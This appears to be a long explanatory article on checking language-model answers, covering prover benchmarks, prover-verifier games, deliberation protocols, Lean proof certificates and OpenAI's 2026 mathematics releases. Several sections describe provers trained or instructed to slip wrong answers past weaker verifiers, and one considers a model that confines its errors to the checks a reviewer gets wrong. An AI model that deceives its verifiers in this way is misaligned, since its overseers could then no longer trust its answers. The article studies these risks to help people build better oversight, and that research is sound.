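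Sol's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Sol averaged 21.0 interactive cases, with a standard deviation of 2.6, when Shu and colleagues ran the benchmark three times, so 24 was above its average. Claude 5 Opus, with 18, is only three cases below that average. Terra's three runs averaged 9.3 and varied much less. The harness also affects the score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 cases with one harness and 7 with another. The totals combine six very different protocols, so a score of 24 out of 40 doesn't mean that Sol would succeed in 60 per cent of QBF sessions.

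### Why proofs failed

An agent can fail because it has no workable method or because it carries out a good method badly. Shu and colleagues sorted all 40 interactive runs by Sol and by Terra accordingly:

| Outcome | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Proof accepted | 24 | 9 |
| Suitable method, but no accepted proof | 8 | 7 |
| No adequate method | 8 | 24 |

They also looked for *execution faults*, such as a message in the wrong format, a lost record of the conversation, or an attempt to open files outside the permitted folder. These occurred in 7 of Sol's runs (17.5 per cent) and 18 of Terra's (45 per cent). None of those runs ended in an accepted proof. Some also lacked a suitable method, so fixing the faults alone would not have made them all succeed.

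An exact verifier won't overlook a misplaced bracket or let the prover resend a page, as a human reader might. Some of the sum-check cases run to hundreds of rounds, and a single wrong number in any round ends the session. This strictness makes an acceptance trustworthy, but it also means that an agent can understand a problem and still get no credit.

Time was the other constraint. Sol's successful runs averaged 269 seconds and its failed runs 532, and many of the failed runs lasted until the time limit. Terra's failed runs were shorter, averaging 436 seconds, partly because execution faults can end a session early. A longer limit might therefore help Sol more than Terra, though Shu and colleagues didn't try one.

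### What helped, and what the agents couldn't do without

Shu and colleagues next gave Terra three kinds of advice on the same 40 cases. An "engineer" prompt covered practical matters, such as recording Arthur's messages and leaving time to submit. A "student" prompt described a general approach to each family. An "expert" prompt explained how the instance was built and outlined a strategy for it. For a pair of graphs, the student prompt suggested looking for an invariant, a property that renumbering the points can't change. The expert prompt said which local structure to recover and which odd-or-even calculation would tell the graphs apart.

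| Advice | Cases passed | No adequate method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 24 |
| Student | 9 | 18 |

With the student prompt, Terra had a suitable method in six more cases but completed no more proofs than before. With the engineer prompt it passed 14, even though agents already had standard instructions to keep about 100 seconds for checking and submission. With the expert prompt it passed 22, about as many as Sol averaged without help. Much of the gap between the two models therefore seems to come from finding the right idea for each instance. The manager couldn't supply that idea, because nobody has told her how her rota problem was built.

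Every agent relied heavily on running code. A model that succeeds as a prover does so mainly by writing a program to do the prover's arithmetic. Shu and colleagues took away all tools except the connection to Arthur for 18 certificate cases involving weighted formulas, network flows and covering a set with low-weight subsets. Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2, and the few successes were on small instances. The interactive protocols involve long calculations with 61-bit numbers, so removing tools there would probably lower scores at least as much.

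Experience with these tasks may carry over to others. Shu and colleagues had models write study guides from the records of certificate and interactive sessions, then gave the guides to models working on 48 formal-tool cases. Terra passed 51 per cent of the cases with a guide based on Sol's sessions and 36 per cent with a guide written without any records. Sol improved from 65 to 73 per cent with a guide from its own sessions, but its results varied so much between runs that the gain could be chance. On AlgoVeri, an outside benchmark for verified programs, Sol did slightly worse with its guide.

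### How the choice of cases affects the scores

Every case in Merlin-Bench has a hidden structure that makes it manageable. One certificate case has 3,840 true-or-false variables and 65,248 weighted conditions. The task is to find an assignment that minimizes the total weight of broken conditions. The variables lie in 240 layers of 16, and each condition involves only one layer or two neighbouring ones, so a program can work through the layers in order and store the best result for each of the 65,536 settings of the current layer, instead of trying 2³⁸⁴⁰ assignments. The generator shuffles and relabels everything to hide the layers.

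The manager's rota could have a similar structure, perhaps because few nurses work on more than one ward. If it doesn't, these scores are a poor guide to how an agent would do. A sum-check case can have 400 variables, and without a shortcut any agent would have to add up 2⁴⁰⁰ values.

The selection also depended on Sol. An AI agent built the cases, and each one stayed in only if Sol could complete the proof within 600 seconds when given the hidden structure and a reference solution. Every case is therefore feasible for Sol with help, but may not be feasible for the other models. At least one less capable model also had to fail each case without that help. Both rules tend to widen the gap between Sol and weaker models, and the first may favour Sol over rivals of similar strength. The ten models include none from Google, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, so the scores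 don't measure what the best agents can do now.

The benchmark uses only true claims, so its scores measure only how well agents play the honest prover. The two-session test described earlier would measure how they behave when they have a false claim to defend.

The soundness errors in the table come from mathematical proofs about the protocols, which don't show that the verifier programs achieve them. The AI agent that built the cases also wrote the verifiers, and it checked that they rejected various invalid proofs and badly formed messages. Human reviewers approved every case, but Shu and colleagues say the reviewers concentrated on the checking process and on whether the cases made sense, not on the details of the code. Honest provers don't expose mistakes in a verifier, so rewarding capable agents for getting false claims accepted would be a much better test of the code.

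## Language models and people as verifiers

An exact verifier needs a formal claim, and most questions people ask language models are never stated formally. Instead, a second language model or a person usually reads the answer and decides whether to accept it.

An exact verifier's soundness error bounds the chance that it accepts a wrong answer from any prover, but researchers can only estimate a learned verifier's error by testing it on a sample of wrong answers. If it accepts 3 out of 1,000, that rate applies only to those answers and the provers that wrote them. A more capable prover, or the same one after more training, may find arguments for wrong answers that the verifier accepts nearly every time.

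Repetition also helps less than it does in the graph protocol, where the verifier flips a new coin each round. A model that misreads a clause in a contract will probably misread it again on the tenth attempt, because the mistake comes from its parameters rather than from chance.

### Training a verifier as a game

One response is to train the verifier against provers that try to fool it. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed such *prover-verifier games* between neural networks in 2021. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends them to conversations with several rounds.

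For a given pair of strategies, let R be the verifier's probability of rejecting a true claim, for whichever true claim makes it highest. Let A be its probability of accepting a false claim, again in the worst case. Each player tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

verifier's loss = R + A

prover's loss = R − A.

The prover tries to get every claim accepted, while the verifier tries to accept only true ones. The prover therefore lies when the claim is false and is otherwise honest.

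A verifier that accepts everything has R = 0 and A = 1, so its loss is 1. A verifier that ignores the claim and tosses a coin also has a loss of 1. A single round of the graph protocol reduces the loss to 1/2, and further rounds bring it close to 0. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. No verifier that ignores the claim can meet this condition.

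Soundness must hold against a prover that knows the verifier's program, so the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then chooses its best reply. If the verifier has chosen as well as it can, knowing that the prover will reply this way, the result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. In an approximate equilibrium, each player's loss can exceed its best possible loss by some tolerance.

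The theorem mostly restates the definition of an interactive proof, since the losses are built from completeness and soundness errors. If the players can use all the strategies that the original definition allows, the game can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, because IP = PSPACE. The theorem adds an optimisation problem, which is the kind of problem neural-network training is meant to solve.

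The losses have to measure the worst case. If 99 per cent of the claims in training are true, a verifier that accepts everything is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but its soundness error is 1. Anil and colleagues proposed a game in which the prover sends one message and the losses are averages. Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium of that game need not be a valid proof system.

### Why training may not get there

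A verifier can be trained only on claims that somebody has collected, so it may do well on a million of them and still fail on one that nobody included. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a low average error on a sample leads to a low worst-case error under extra conditions, including that the worst case in the sample is close to the worst case overall. Alternatively, a third player could search for the claims on which the verifier does worst, but this player must be able to produce any claim and know which claims are true.

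The verifier also has to anticipate how the prover will adapt. Write L for the verifier's loss, v for its parameters and p for the prover's. A small change in v alters the loss in two ways:

dL/dv = ∂L/∂v + (dp/dv)(∂L/∂p).

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect of the prover's new best reply. Computing the second term exactly involves a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for each of the prover's parameters, so even a prover with only a million parameters has a table with a trillion entries. Approximations that need less computation exist, but some may not converge. The convergence results that Hammond and Adam-Day cite are local. They concern points where neither player gains from a small change, although a very different strategy might be much better.

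A failure of this kind makes the verifier look safer than it is. If training never finds the prover's best lie, the measured loss is too low, and no one can tell this from the training record.

### Graphs and programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested several protocols on a dataset of 10,000 random graphs with about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic. The networks compared points by their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours, and so on, with one more step for each layer. By limiting the layers, they could make a verifier too weak to solve the task alone.

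When one prover and the verifier exchanged messages over several rounds, the verifier learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The verifier can use a simple method, picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a similar point in the other. This method doesn't work when the prover sends only one message, and that protocol brought no improvement. Debate and a protocol with two cooperating provers brought no improvement either, although two provers can prove more in theory. Hammond and Adam-Day think the method is harder to learn with more than one prover.

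The method isn't sound for all graphs. In both a hexagon and a pair of triangles, every point has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours. Whichever point a prover named as the match, a network that compares points only by these neighbour counts would compute identical values for both graphs. The researchers chose pairs that such comparisons can tell apart, so their measured accuracy doesn't reflect this weakness.

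The second experiment used Python programming exercises. For each exercise, Hammond and Adam-Day took two correct solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. The provers were copies of GPT-4o and the verifiers were copies of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both released by OpenAI in 2024. Over eight rounds, they collected conversations, kept those in which the verifier reached the right verdict on the program, and trained both models on them.

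All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11 per cent, came from conversations with one prover and with two cooperating provers. To approximate the worst case, the researchers had the verifier judge each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols clearly reduced this number, and two cooperating provers reduced it most.

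Part of the gain in accuracy probably came from a weak baseline. The baseline verifier, which was trained alone, rejected too many programs, and training only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the right answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while the average accuracy of the conversational protocols changed little. The worst-case results improved for every protocol. They say that their method shouldn't "be understood as guaranteeing safety" and point out that the game trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

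### Training models to write checkable solutions

A few months earlier, OpenAI had tested whether training a model against a small verifier also makes its answers easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

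The team then trained the model as a prover with two roles, assigned in the prompt. In the *helpful* role, the model earned a reward for correct solutions that a small verifier rated highly, and in the *sneaky* role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly. In each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

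Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model. The prover solved more problems than that model but fewer than the one trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggest that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem in whatever way worked best and another rewrote the solution for readers.

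The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later mistakes, but this result comes from a pilot study that the team considers flawed.

To test how hard the verifiers were to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against them with three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. A prover trained ten times longer or by another method might still succeed. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family as the helpful one, and they can't test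 all of those.

A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. One as large as the prover stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict its mistakes.

This training requires problems with known answers, and the experiment used only fairly easy ones with standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that clear writing would carry over to other subjects but didn't test this. They also expected verifiers to learn much faster if they could ask questions over several turns. Later researchers have tried such conversations with trained models, as Hammond and Adam-Day did, and with models that had no special training for either role.

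### Deciding when not to answer

*Prover-Verifier Deliberation* uses existing models without further training. It aims to identify which answers to trust and withhold the rest. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) describe a prover that answers a multiple-choice question and breaks its argument into three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. The prover may then defend the claim or change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

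The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the table, the first model is the prover and the second is the verifier. The last row is a simpler method that runs one model eight times on each question and reports an answer only if all eight agree.

| Method | Questions answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% |
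| The same pair, at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight answers agree | 72% | 91.5% |

Asking Sonnet eight times gave more answers and higher accuracy than deliberation with a required challenge. Deliberation used fewer model calls per question, about six with the required challenge and three in its basic version, but it is not clearly better. Combining the two methods is more promising, since on the 107 questions where both were confident, 96.3 per cent of the answers were right.

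High accuracy on the reported answers doesn't always mean that the verifier did much to raise it. With the two Gemini models, the verifier withheld many answers, and 90.7 per cent of them were right because the prover was good at these questions.

Sedoc and colleagues state that "formal soundness and completeness guarantees do not transfer" to their protocol. The prover may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and the verifier may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. They also assume that the prover defends the answer it considers best and doesn't try to fool the verifier.

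These limits showed on harder questions. Sonnet answered 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and 15.2 per cent of the answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with about 22 per cent of the rest. The difference may be due to chance, but the verifier clearly wasn't helping. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59 per cent of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31 per cent of the rest.

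Sedoc and colleagues describe the failure as a warning sign that people can detect without knowing the correct answers. But comparing the accuracy of accepted and withheld answers requires knowing which ones are right, as the same three researchers acknowledge in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published four months later. That paper also reports how often Haiku accepted wrong answers from Sonnet under different conditions.

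| What Sonnet was doing | Questions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a wrong answer on instruction | GPQA Diamond | 12 of 198 (6.1%) |
| The same, and told that the verifier was a smaller model | GPQA Diamond | 18 of 198 (9.1%) |
| Making honest mistakes | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| Making honest mistakes | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32.1%) |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Honest mistakes got through more often than deliberate lies, probably because Sonnet makes honest mistakes mainly on hard questions, while in the first two tests it also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. All four rates describe the same verifier, but none of them is its soundness error. Sonnet was only instructed to deceive, not trained to, and a prover trained to fool Haiku might succeed much more often.

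### When a person's questions amount to a proof

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also gives conditions that limit a person's risk of accepting a false claim when questioning a model. The claim must be definitely true or false and must stay fixed during the review. The person then carries out a series of checks, and the limit on the risk depends on six numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
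| q | Highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly |
| c | Lowest chance that the person does a check correctly |
| a | Lowest chance that an honest model's reply is good enough for the check |
| T | Most rounds the person can manage before tiring |
| δ | Highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim |
| γ | Highest acceptable chance of failing to accept a true one |

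To expose a false claim, the person must do the check correctly, and the check must reveal the problem. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes a check with probability at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects if it doesn't within T rounds.

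If the claim is false, the score is multiplied by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise falls to zero. Its average therefore never grows, whatever the model replies. The score starts at 1, so it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20; otherwise its average would exceed 1. Likewise, it reaches any threshold 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the claim is true and the person needs K passed checks, the claim is accepted with probability at least (ac)ᴷ, since K good replies and K correct checks are enough.

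For example, suppose a person asks a language model for the product of A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model gives 51 instead of 50. To check the answer, the person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the model's product times the same list. The list (1, 1) gives (41, 93) and (41, 94), which exposes the mistake, but (1, 0) gives (19, 43) both times, so the person would miss it. A wrong product passes this test with probability at most 1/2, however large the matrices are.

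Suppose q = 1/2 and a = c = 0.99, close to the values that the paper assumes. Then r is 0.505. If the person accepts a 5 per cent risk of believing a false claim, the score has to reach 20. It is 15.4 after four passed checks and 30.4 after five, so the person needs five. A true claim is then accepted with probability at least 90.4 per cent. A sixth check would lower this figure to 88.6 per cent, because every check adds another chance of error. With γ set at 10 per cent, five is the only number of checks that meets both targets.

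In the paper's example of multiplying 20-by-20 matrices, five such checks meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices out once does not, because the person is assumed to make a mistake in that longer task 6.2 per cent of the time. If the assumed figure for how demanding the multiplication is were half as large, direct multiplication would meet both targets too.

### How plausible the conditions are

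The bound q is easiest to justify when the person draws checks at random from a complete list. Suppose an organiser checks a ten-session conference timetable against 100 requirements. If one requirement is broken, a random draw picks it with probability 1/100, so q is 0.99. With c = 0.9 and δ = 5 per cent, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Even if the model's replies are always good enough, the lower bound on the chance that a correct timetable passes them all is 0.9³³², or less than one in a trillion. It would be better to check each of the 100 requirements once.

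The sum-check protocol detects even a single exception almost every time, but its checks require long calculations with large numbers, which a program does far better than a person.

People also prefer to ask about whatever looks suspicious. This could make the bound on q fail, because the model's replies would influence what the person looks at next. The theorem allows such questions if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead, but its guarantee doesn't count anything the other questions might reveal. If only one round in five is random, checking the timetable takes 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

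The bound on c is the hardest to justify. It must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives accurate replies that are hard to follow, so a high average success rate isn't enough. If the hospital manager thinks "on call" means "off duty", she may get 95 per cent of checks right but every check involving on-call shifts wrong. A model that detected this pattern could confine its errors to those checks. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations from language models made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

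The bound on a matters only for true claims. If the model's replies are worse than expected, the person rejects more of its correct answers but is no more likely to accept a false one. The limit T depends partly on the person's stamina, and c may fall as the person tires.

The guarantee covers one review of one claim, so each changed answer adds to the risk of accepting a false one, as retries do with an exact verifier. If δ is 5 per cent and the reviews are independent, a model that submits ten false answers in turn could have up to a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

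For the review to count as an interactive proof in the original sense, the person would have to keep within the definition's limits on the verifier's time and the number of rounds. Also, (ac)ᴷ would have to exceed δ by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast. The original definition describes what happens as problems grow without limit, which has no clear meaning for a person whose time is limited. The bounds on error don't depend on whether the review meets this definition, and they apply to a single review of any size, provided that q, c and a are right.

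Nobody has measured these numbers for real reviewers, and the paper's experiments involved only language models. The conditions are also in tension, because if a check is precise enough to give a reliable value of q, a program could often do it with fewer mistakes. A person is most useful when the check is clear but a program cannot get the evidence, as when the manager phones a nurse to ask whether she agreed to work on Sunday.

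## How hard answers from models are checked in practice

The strongest checks that people now apply to answers from language models use certificates. The model writes a proof once, and a fixed program checks it without replying to the model. Shu and colleagues point out that this is also an interactive proof in which the prover sends a single message. If the checking program is correct, its soundness error is zero.

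The simplest certificate is the solution itself, such as a rota that the hospital manager's computer checks against her rules. A claim that no rota satisfies the rules needs a different kind of certificate, which can be enormous.

### Certificates that no solution exists

SAT solvers usually write these certificates in a format called DRAT. A DRAT proof lists clauses to add to the formula or delete from it and, like a resolution proof, ends with the empty clause. Take a formula with four clauses:

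(x or y), (not x or y), (x or not y), (not x or not y).

The proof has two lines. The first adds the clause "y". To check it, the checker sets y to false. The clause (x or y) then forces x to be true, while (not x or y) forces x to be false, so y has to be true. The second line is the empty clause. With y true, the last two clauses of the formula force x to be both true and false, so no assignment works. The checker only follows forced values until two of them conflict, without searching.

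DRAT also allows a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, if a simple test shows that adding it can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. A proof can use this to introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable z that is true exactly when x and y both are. Abbreviations make it possible to prove in a manageable length that 40 nurses can't cover 41 shifts, which resolution alone can't do. Deletions just save memory by removing clauses that the rest of the proof doesn't use.

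Some claims still need huge proofs. In 2017, Marijn Heule settled a century-old problem known as Schur Number Five. The problem is to find the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no two numbers and their sum all share a colour (the two numbers may be equal). The answer is 160. A list of 160 colours proves that 160 is possible, but the proof that 161 is impossible takes up two petabytes, which would take about six months to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Heule checked all of it with a program that had been formally proved correct.

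### What Lean's kernel checks

Most mathematical claims can't be expressed as a Boolean formula. For these, models increasingly write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. As in Isabelle, a small core program, called the *kernel* in Lean, checks every step. A Lean proof is a piece of code. To prove that some number is larger than n, for example, the code can supply n + 1 and a proof that n is less than n + 1. The search that found the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

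A dishonest prover could still undermine the kernel's check by adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial, redefining a symbol, or leaving a gap. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and careful projects publish the list. Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* publishes it for four theorems about fluids, which depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and contain no gaps. It also states what the theorems don't establish, such as whether the solutions are unique.

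Comparator checks Lean proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and Comparator tests whether the submitted code proves that statement using only permitted axioms. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program isolates the submitted code from the rest of the computer, exports the proof, and can check it with a second kernel, nanoda, as well as Lean's own. When both kernels are used, an invalid proof that one wrongly accepts will pass only if the other wrongly accepts it too. In Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark built on Comparator, a model solves a problem if and only if Comparator accepts its proof.

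Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, and mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the *de Bruijn factor*. Lance Fortnow, who helped find the first form of the sum-check protocol, suspects in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that this factor is very large in complexity theory. One of his readers reports factors of around 1,000 for proofs about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Writing such long proofs took teams of volunteers years until recently, but now a language model can write the code. Fortnow mentions that Anthropic had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before, and that it "hardly caused a stir".

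### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that such a flow can break down. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, took 88 hours to find a flow whose speed grows without bound in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

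The Lean code proves two theorems, which are described in OpenAI's accompanying repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The first is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth initial flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is much the same, but for a fluid in a space that repeats periodically, and without the condition on energy. These are alternatives C and D in the official description of the problem, and a proof of either would settle it.

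Both theorems include an external force, so they don't show that a viscous fluid can break down without one. OpenAI did prove a breakdown without a force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and the repository also contains a Lean proof of that result.

OpenAI's own model wrote the Lean version of the proof, but nobody has to trust the model or the company about the logic. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can rerun the check, and the repository explains how to do so with Comparator. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The check isn't enough for the Clay Institute's prize, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI says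 it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

Much of the criticism since then has been about credit and haste. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for publishing before it had written the proof up properly and cited earlier work. Lean can't help with such disputes, because a theorem's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

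The same difficulty had come up in August, when OpenAI released ten results by an earlier model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then formalised each argument. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

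### Proofs that only people can check

A proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers to check it. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), where it published its model's attempts at ten research problems.

Mathematicians also had to read an argument to check a disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, on which they published remarks in May. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so a disproof has to describe infinitely many arrangements and prove how many unit distances each contains.

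It is much harder to find experts to read proofs when hundreds arrive at once. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in complexity theory. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* described this proof as unconfirmed at the time.

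About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository's figure, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said about half the results were released without full verification. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but the group did not endorse the proofs, as Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses.

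The first errors were found within a day. One manuscript had a wrong sign in a central argument, and two others depended on it, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 more, repairing the proof in some and correcting the claim in others. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof.

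People have examined only a small part of the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He told reporters that seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal verification. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its output described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". The model's error rate at judging proofs is unknown, so its verdict is a reason to look more closely at the proof but not to reject it.

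A Lean proof would not necessarily make such a manuscript readable, or even correct in every line. The kernel checks only the code, so the prose may contain a mistake that the code avoids. This matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, provided the theorem in the code is the one in the manuscript's title.

### The translation gap

A checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement means what the person asked.

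Suppose a model has to decide whether the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n always stays below 1. It doesn't, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is already 13/12. But Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 all equal 0. If the formal version uses natural numbers throughout, the sum is always 0, and the kernel will accept a valid proof that it stays below 1, even though this is the wrong answer to the original question.

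A missing condition can cause the same problem. The Navier–Stokes problem concerns fluids that can't be compressed, so as much fluid must flow into any region as out of it. If a formal version of alternative C didn't require this of the initial flow, a prover could choose an initial flow that violates it. No solution could start from such a flow, so the "breakdown" would take only a few lines to prove.

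Mathematicians worry that a formal statement may be coded wrongly. When someone claimed an earlier Navier–Stokes solution, a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) turned to the formal statement he said he was using. Tomas Skrivan, a participant, remembered the repository it came from as mostly AI-generated and full of problems. Readers of Fortnow's post thought a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean, although one of them thought a large group of agents might find and exploit such a bug.

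Even a faithful translation of a problem may be easier than the problem people had in mind. In late 2025, Aristotle, a proof-writing system made by the company Harmonic, proved a statement listed as number 124 among Erdős's open problems, that every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. That version allows the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. Aristotle's proof did not settle a harder version, from a 1996 paper, that excludes the zeroth power.

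Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh measured the effect of bad translations in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025). They found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. They then had one model translate the English into Lean and another prove the result. The best published success rates were 97 per cent for translating and 69 per cent for proving, so about 67 per cent of the problems should have come out right if the two steps were independent, but only about 36 per cent did. After the team corrected the dataset, the figure rose to 70 per cent. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on training models to translate mathematics, found that human experts make such mistakes too, with errors of meaning in up to 38.5 per cent of the statements they had formalised.

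These rates come from datasets that few people had read closely, so they would be much too pessimistic for a famous statement that hundreds of specialists inspect. They seem more relevant to the October manuscripts or a hospital's rules. Reading the formal statements is still far less work than reading the proofs. For the ten results of August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with the claims instead of working through 249 pages. It also notes that the listed review status was only "agent-reviewed".

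The manager can test her translation on cases she already understands. If she runs last year's rotas through the formula, those that broke a rule should fail and the rest should pass. In the example with fractions, working out the formal sum for n = 4 and getting 0 would expose the mistake. Such tests catch many errors, but not those that affect only cases she didn't try.

### Proving which model gave an answer

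Companies and researchers also use the sum-check protocol to prove that a particular model produced a particular output. A customer who pays for a large model may want proof that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one, and a regulator may want proof that the public is using the same model that passed its tests.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Take the product from the earlier example, in which A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The tables then become the polynomials

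A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k, B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j, C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij,

and C(i, j) is the sum of A(i, k)B(k, j) over k = 0 and k = 1. The protocol checks this sum at a random point.

1. The verifier draws i = 2 and j = 3, and computes C(2, 3) = 100 from the claimed product.
2. The prover sends A(2, X)B(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X). Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100.
3. The verifier draws X = 4, where the polynomial equals 9 × 16 = 144. It works out A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16 from the two tables and accepts.

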